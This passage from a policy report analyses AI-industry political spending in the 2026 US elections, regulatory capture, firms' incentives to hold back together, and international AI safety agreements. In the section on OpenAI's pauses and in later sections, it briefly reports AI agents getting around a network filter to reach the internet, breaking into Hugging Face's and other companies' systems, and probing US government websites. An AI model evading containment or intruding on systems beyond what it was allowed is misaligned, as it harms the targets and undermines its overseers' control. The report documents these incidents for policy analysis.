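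| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI-industry money a liability for politicians | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Leading the Future's affiliates spent 36.0 million dollars on federal candidates and Public First's spent 26.8 million, according to PaidForPolitics' *AI & data centers* (2026), which uses official filings up to 11 November. Gage gives 27.9 million for the opponents of strict rules and 44.4 million for all the groups that favour them. Gage's figure for the opponents matches PaidForPolitics' count of spending in favour of candidates, so it seems to leave out 8.2 million spent against one candidate. With that included, the opponents spent roughly 36 million and the groups in favour 44 million.

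Olson would not have expected the supporters of a diffuse benefit to match a concentrated industry's spending, let alone exceed it. They did so largely because part of the industry funded them. According to Gage, Anthropic gave 40 million dollars to Public First's non-profit arm, though *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports a condition that its donations not be used on elections. In the terms of critical mass theory, one very rich contributor supplied much of the money that millions of citizens would not give.

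Lobbying of officials has also grown. According to the companies' own disclosures, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from about $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums were still small for companies of their size.

### Did the money win?

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, where Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, was a candidate. Public First's network spent $15.0 million supporting Bores, and Leading the Future's spent $8.2 million opposing him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. The result is weak evidence of the power of money, because the side that spent nearly twice as much lost, though opponents of strict rules could still cite it as a warning to other politicians. Bores told reporters that the spending had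 raised the profile of AI as an issue.

After that, Leading the Future became cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that by 26 October the group had spent only 7.4 million dollars on the general election and had 34 million left in cash. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

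Of the money that opponents of strict rules spent in decided general-election races, 69% backed the winner, compared with 44% of all outside money in those elections, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026). But a group can raise this share by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. The cryptocurrency industry, whose methods the AI groups copied, did this. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the industry's main super PAC network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

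Leading the Future did worse in close races. Gage counts three such races, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts one, the Senate race in South Carolina. Both say it lost every close race they counted.

All three losing candidates on Gage's list were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats. Party explains most of the other results too. Public First supported candidates of both parties for their views on AI, and its Democrats won while most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, whose defeat is the only one on the list that a national swing to the Democrats cannot explain.

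The elections are therefore good evidence that concentrated money could not protect its candidates in a wave election, but weak evidence of its effect in a normal year. They also don't show how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That view seems safer, since people can call an issue important and still vote for their usual party.

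Voters' concerns also differ from what frontier safety laws regulate. WilmerHale reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. A policy entrepreneur can use voters' anger over these issues to get legislators to consider rules on catastrophic risk, but legislators may find it easier to satisfy voters by limiting data centres.

Hashim nevertheless expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Democrats would need only a few Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and members have less reason to fear the industry's money. President Trump would still have to sign it. If he does, the usual pattern of entrepreneurial politics suggests a long struggle over how an agency applies the law, after most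 voters have stopped paying attention.

### A race against the industry's political power

The economist Steven Callander thinks that delay favours the firms. In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) observes that nobody yet knows the best rules for AI and that officials learn about its harms mainly by watching people use it, so waiting lets them write better rules. But as use grows, the industry also becomes richer and politically stronger, and by the time officials know which rules to adopt, they may be unable to impose them.

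Suppose an industry can spend 10 million dollars on politics in its first year, and that this amount doubles every year. Suppose also that a legislature can pass a rule only if the industry can spend no more than 50 million dollars a year opposing it. If officials find the right rule in the third year, the industry can spend 40 million and the rule passes. If they find it in the fourth, the industry can spend 80 million and the rule fails. Slowing the industry down might not help, because officials would then learn more slowly too.

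Political power takes more than money in Callander's account. He lists four ingredients:

- the number of voters who depend on the industry
- the public's sympathy for it
- its money
- whether its supporters live where their votes count

In 2026 frontier AI firms had plenty of money, but they employed few people for their size and had little public sympathy. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their own area, according to Campaign Legal Center.

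Callander's own example, the cryptocurrency industry, also now weakens his argument. He called the industry alarming because it had become the largest political contributor of the 2024 elections, when it helped defeat Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who favoured regulating it. In 2026 it spent 64 million dollars to stop Brown returning to the Senate, White reports, but Brown won. Wealth turned into political power much less reliably than Callander's argument assumes. Still, one election does not settle a race that he expects to last for years, and AI firms may gain sympathy and supporters as more people use their products and work with them.

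Political power can also distort how the technology develops. The first firms to succeed in the market are the first to gain influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Later firms then have reason to copy those methods even if others would work better. The choice of threshold in SB 1047 shows how this could happen. A law that counts only the computing used in training burdens a firm that relies on huge training runs more than one whose models use more computing when answering. Each firm therefore has a reason to lobby over a definition that few voters would understand.

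Callander suggests two remedies. Congress could give an agency authority over AI before the industry is strong and protect the agency from later political pressure, though the industry might then capture the agency. Or Congress could keep the sources of political power in separate companies, for example by dividing the firms with the most money from those with many workers and a popular product. Firms that compete in politics might also reveal what they know about one another's risks, although the essay mentions earlier work by Callander and Hongyi Li suggesting that more market competition makes it harder for officials to learn what firms know. The essay offers no data or formal model for these arguments.

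The AI industry has already split without such a law. Its two best-known specialist firms are linked to rival campaigns, which is roughly what Callander hoped regulation would achieve. The earlier examples in which five firms all opposed a rule therefore describe frontier AI poorly. But the split depends on the decisions of a few executives, and it may not survive a bill that threatens both firms equally.

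### What regulators hear

Election spending is one possible route to capture, but there are others. In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and asked how the industry influenced regulation. Fifteen described agenda-setting, which means steering what officials regard as the problem. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research and nine its control of information. The interviewees worried most about weak or missing regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily. These interviews record what informed people suspected in 2024, and 17 are too few to show how often any of these methods worked.

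Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested whether firms use their technical knowledge to overwhelm officials. American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule. If firms were using this tactic, their comments should be unusually full of evidence. Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in each of 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI.

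Businesses were the largest group of commenters, with 709 comments, but universities, government bodies, trade associations and civil society groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet been through peer review, compared with 38% for universities, although this comparison is based on only 117 citations by businesses.

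Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone are little evidence that industry is capturing regulators through information. That conclusion is reasonable but limited, because the study counts citations and does not measure whether agencies changed anything in response. A company that officials already know may not need citations, and it can make its case in private meetings or in testimony to Congress. Trade associations cited more law and government material than individual companies did, so firms may be leaving the detailed work to them. Earlier research that Tran and colleagues cite found that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules.

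The study also unintentionally illustrates Olson's argument, because thousands of citizens commented but few had enough at stake to write at length. Before the analysis, Tran and colleagues removed 10,452 short comments, since earlier work suggested that these rarely contain anything of substance. Individuals had written 8,327 of them.

### Does any firm have DuPont's reasons?

DuPont came to support limits on CFCs because it expected regulation anyway, wanted its rivals bound by the same rules and had substitutes to sell. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for a similar role in AI. It has some of the same reasons, but not the most important one.

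Unlike DuPont, Anthropic has no substitute to sell, and a safety law does not by itself create a new market for an AI firm. A reputation for safety may attract some business customers, but strict rules could reduce that advantage by making every firm safer. Anthropic also earns nearly all its money from AI, so a badly designed rule could hurt it far more than losing CFCs could have hurt DuPont, which sold many other products.

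The desire for equal burdens is a closer match. Suppose an AI firm already spends 100 million dollars a year on safety tests that its rivals skip. A law requiring the tests would add 100 million dollars a year to each rival's costs without raising the firm's own. A purely selfish firm would therefore support rules up to the level of its own practice and oppose stricter ones. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the law would formalise what it and many other developers already did. The draft bill of October 2026 also fits the selfish account, since it would have replaced some state laws with federal rules that safety advocates found too weak.

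Anthropic's leaders may sincerely believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that companies under competitive pressure cannot be trusted to restrain themselves. The company's donations support this reading, because they far exceed any fine under SB 53 and benefit rivals who also fear a catastrophe but pay nothing to prevent one. A moderate bill may also be a sincere attempt to write something a divided Congress would pass. Sincerity and self-interest can coexist, as they probably did at DuPont, and firms that support a rule from mixed motives still make it easier to pass.

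The two readings differ over rules that would place new burdens on Anthropic. One example is the bill Hashim expects in 2027, which would require government approval for the most powerful models. Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for almost three weeks in June 2026 when officials withheld that kind of approval, so it knows what it could lose by supporting the bill.

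## Whether frontier AI firms and states can restrain themselves by agreement

A strict rule puts a frontier AI firm at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have to obey the same one. Firms that fear an AI catastrophe could therefore agree to hold back together, and so could governments. In Olson's terms the firms are an intermediate group, so they may or may not succeed.

### What one firm gains by holding back

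Olson's condition for acting alone needs two more terms to fit an AI firm. Let *V* be the value of a safety measure to the world, *F* the firm's share of that value and *C* the direct cost. Let *L* be the value of the lead that the firm loses to rivals while it holds back, and *P* any benefit that only the firm receives, such as avoiding a lawsuit over its own model. The firm will act alone if

*F* × *V* + *P* > *C* + *L*

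The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an AI accident would cost the world 10 trillion dollars, including the entire value of five firms worth 1 trillion dollars each, so *F*, each firm's share of the loss, is 10%. A firm that adopts the measure lowers the chance of the accident by 0.05 percentage points. This reduction is worth 5 billion dollars to the world and 0.5 billion to the firm. The measure costs the firm 0.3 billion, and a lead over its rivals is worth 2 billion.

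| What happens | Firm's gain (billions) | Firm's cost (billions) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone and keeps its lead | 0.5 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| It acts alone and loses its lead | 0.5 | 2.3 | −1.8 |
| It acts alone and loses its lead, but avoids 2 billion in losses of its own | 2.5 | 2.3 | +0.2 |
| All five firms act | 2.5 | 0.3 | +2.2 |
| The other four act and it does not | 4.0 | 0 | +4.0 |

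In the last row, the firm gets 2 billion in safety from the others and a lead worth another 2 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm does better by not acting, yet all five would be better off if they all acted. The dilemma comes from the lost lead, since the measure would otherwise pay for itself.

The result depends heavily on how much the measure reduces the risk. If the firm's leaders thought it lowered the chance of an accident by 0.25 percentage points, the firm's own gain would be 2.5 billion, and they would act alone even if it meant losing their lead. Two firms with the same finances could make opposite choices because their leaders disagree about the danger.

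### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its most advanced work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered the latest models intended for release, and the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold afterwards. OpenAI's main reasons were that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that its forthcoming Astra model might be capable of very serious cyberattacks.

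On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm the filter was fixed and test the system further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not get online.

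Both pauses look more like self-protection than altruism. OpenAI was repairing faults in its own systems and had a good deal to lose by leaving them alone, so *P* in the condition above was large. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI also had to warn federal agencies about its agents' behaviour on their websites.

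OpenAI probably lost little of its lead. If its nearest rival is three months behind, a two-week pause gives up at most about a sixth of that lead. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers also kept running during the September pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报.

Still, OpenAI wrote that the safeguards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as what it monitors. The next company that an escaped agent might have attacked also benefits from the safeguards without paying for them.

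A firm would more clearly be providing a collective good if its own systems were working properly and it slowed down because the whole field was moving too fast. Anthropic did not do this in response to the August pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that might call for a pause. Anthropic later moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, but this followed break-ins by its own models.

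Some restraint is now also legally required. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces the risks covered by California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act.

### Calls to slow down together

Employees of the leading firms have described their problem in nearly the same terms as the table. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI research could soon become automated and outrun human control. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped to shape the statement's wording. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports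 that the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace by 12 September.

These statements fit a prisoner's dilemma, but they would also suit a firm that wanted to hold back its rivals. *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports suspicions that companies losing their lead wanted to change the rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, publicly opposed such thinking on the day the companies endorsed the July statement, although Meta's chief scientist had signed it.

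A firm also gives up much less by asking for tools to slow down than by slowing down. A firm that really faces the dilemma should accept a binding limit if its rivals accept the same one, but none of the firms has yet had to make that choice.

### What states have at stake

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's scheme can be adapted to AI by treating vulnerability as the harm a government expects from AI, and abatement cost as what the country would give up by restraining its developers. The ratings below are this report's own, based on governments' statements and actions, and do not come from a published study.

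| State | Perceived vulnerability | Cost of restraint | Predicted type | Behaviour so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Low, in the president's view | High, because it leads | Dragger | Prefers voluntary promises |
| China | Unclear | High, because it wants to catch up | Dragger or intermediate | Agreed an incident channel with the US |
| Britain | High | Fairly low | Pusher | Proposes an agreement for 2027 |
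| Small states with no frontier firm | Varies | Low | Pusher or bystander | Several signed the Paris Call |

Condon reports that President Trump considers fears of AI overblown and has ruled out "putting on brakes" while the United States leads China. But in September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. A few days later Trump said of cooperating with China, "Why would I want to do anything?" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Associated Press, 2026).

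China is harder to classify with a single rating for the cost of restraint, because its interest depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling on model capability would bind American firms first and let Chinese firms catch up, while a freeze on all development would keep China in second place.

In its public statements, Britain's government sounds like a pusher, a state that presses for international controls. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself without human direction. He also believed that AI tools had enabled a recent cyberattack on the ministry that pays benefits and pensions. The government's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).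 Restraint would cost Britain less than it would cost the United States, since Britain's best-known frontier lab, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

Yet under the scheme, a pusher would act without waiting for others, and Britain is waiting. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants common international standards before it introduces its own AI law. It may be waiting only because a British law could achieve little when most frontier models come from elsewhere. Britain is acting alone where it can keep the benefit, with another 500 million pounds for testing AI models and protecting public services from attack.

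Using leaders' statements to measure vulnerability is partly circular, because a president who opposes limits has reason to play down the danger. Recorded incidents would give a different result. OpenAI's agents misbehaved on American government websites in the summer of 2026, which suggests that the United States is as exposed as any other country. If rated on exposure, it would be an intermediate, as it was on ozone, and a serious accident might move its government towards stricter rules.

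Any critical mass must include the United States and probably China, whatever type each state is, because many small states could sign a strict agreement without slowing the development of any frontier model.

### Two agreements and a proposal

| | White House accord, September 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 | Manchester Compact, proposed for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and President Trump | Nine governments and nine companies, on the Dutch list | Britain hopes for the G20 countries |
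| Notable absentees | Chinese firms | US, China, Google, Meta, xAI | Not yet known |
| Outside checks | An external auditor for each firm | Independent evaluation "where appropriate" | Independent experts |
| Penalty | None announced | None | None proposed so far |

Under the White House accord, each company promises strong internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to study the results. Rugaber and colleagues point out that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. The theory of treaties without enforcement would predict this, since it is easy for everybody to sign a promise that requires them to do almost nothing new. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility of making it law later.

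President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments and companies also promise to build warning systems for serious incidents, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the Call contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA, a French safety group, thinks it lacks means of enforcement. The American treasury secretary joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign.

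The Manchester Compact is so far Britain's plan for its year as president of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants agreement on four points: humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it. None of these points would directly limit how capable models become or how fast firms develop them.

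The G20 works by consensus, so either of the two leading AI powers could block the compact, much as one bloc stopped the text at COP31. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of whether they would keep an agreement. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on promises that most of them had made in 2023. The average score was a little over half the maximum, and 11 companies scored zero for protecting their models from theft. The study relied on public disclosures, so it may have missed precautions that companies kept secret. But secret precautions do little to support an agreement,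 because the parties need to be able to check each other's promises.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded in 2023. It helps members share safety research and information about threats. This is the easiest kind of cooperation, because a warning about a common threat can help every member without reducing the sender's lead.

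### Ostrom's conditions

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that so few firms build frontier AI systems that governments can follow what they do without a large increase in their own capacity. But an agreement among only those firms could leave out close competitors, because the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and alter, are only some months behind. If outsiders are six months behind and the members of an agreement stop for a year, the outsiders could catch up halfway through.

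Developers behind the leaders might take longer to catch up if they rely on distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a better one. In that case, slowing the leaders would slow them too. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but it says in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that it has never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the White House accord and the Paris Call. Published lists of the Paris signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and states that others may still join. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

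In communities that managed a resource well, the monitors usually answered to the users. The accord's auditors will not answer to the other members, because each firm chooses its own auditor and a committee of its own board evaluates the reports. A rival may therefore never learn that the firm skipped a test. A small group of firms can behave like Olson's intermediate group only if its members can see who is contributing.

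Outsiders cannot measure an AI training run the way scientists measure CFCs in the air, and even the victims of an AI incident sometimes do not notice it. According to 北京商报, when Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during security tests, two affected companies learned of it only because Anthropic told them. Cooperation therefore depends on firms reporting their own failures, even though reporting exposes them to lawsuits and bad publicity.

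The Paris Call goes a little further than the accord because its signers agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would let rivals compare one another. But a developer has to support independent evaluation only where this is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signers may not have settled how much checking they want, because the published versions differ. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas that need urgent results, but the Canadian version does not.

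Neither agreement sets a penalty for a firm that breaks it. Duball notes that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Governments do have strong powers over individual firms, and a government order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. But such an order is a poor first response to a late incident report, and the communities Ostrom studied usually began with a small penalty.

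*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which applies Ostrom's principles to shared AI resources such as pooled data and computing power, found graduated sanctions to be the least developed area and recommends penalties that rise in steps. Because the paper covers people who share resources rather than rivals who agree to hold back, it supports the same diagnosis for frontier firms only by analogy. Penalties for those firms might start with a public notice, then move to exclusion from shared threat warnings, and then to the loss of government contracts.

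The ozone treaty penalized countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Restricting chip sales might put similar pressure on frontier AI firms, which need enormous numbers of chips. Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, signed the White House accord, but none of the reported steps requires it to refuse chips to firms that stay out. Refusing would also reduce Nvidia's sales, and it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

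Frontier firms have plenty of influence over these agreements, while most of the people a serious AI accident would harm can influence them only through their governments. Those affected had somewhat more of a say in Paris than in Washington. Four civil society groups signed the Call, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models had attacked four months earlier, also signed.

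### How AI differs from CFCs

An AI firm that gives up a dangerous model has no ready substitute to sell, and the loss would be greater for some firms than for others. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models. Google, Meta and Microsoft have other large businesses and could afford restraint more easily, much as DuPont could afford to give up CFCs. Microsoft signed the Paris Call but Google and Meta did not, so being able to afford restraint is not enough to make a firm agree to it.

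A shared slowdown might still save firms money. Suppose each firm spends 3 billion dollars on every new generation of models and releases two a year because its rivals do. If all the firms released one a year instead, each would save 3 billion dollars a year, and none would fall behind the others. The firms would have a selfish reason to support the agreement, as the large CFC producers did. Customers would wait longer for better models, and competition authorities might treat the deal as a cartel. The cartel risk is one reason for firms to want a government in charge of the agreement.

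The saving would last only until newcomers caught up. The large CFC producers moved into substitutes that few other companies could make, but AI firms that slowed down would face competitors that can start from a downloaded model. The firms most likely to catch up are in China, outside both agreements.
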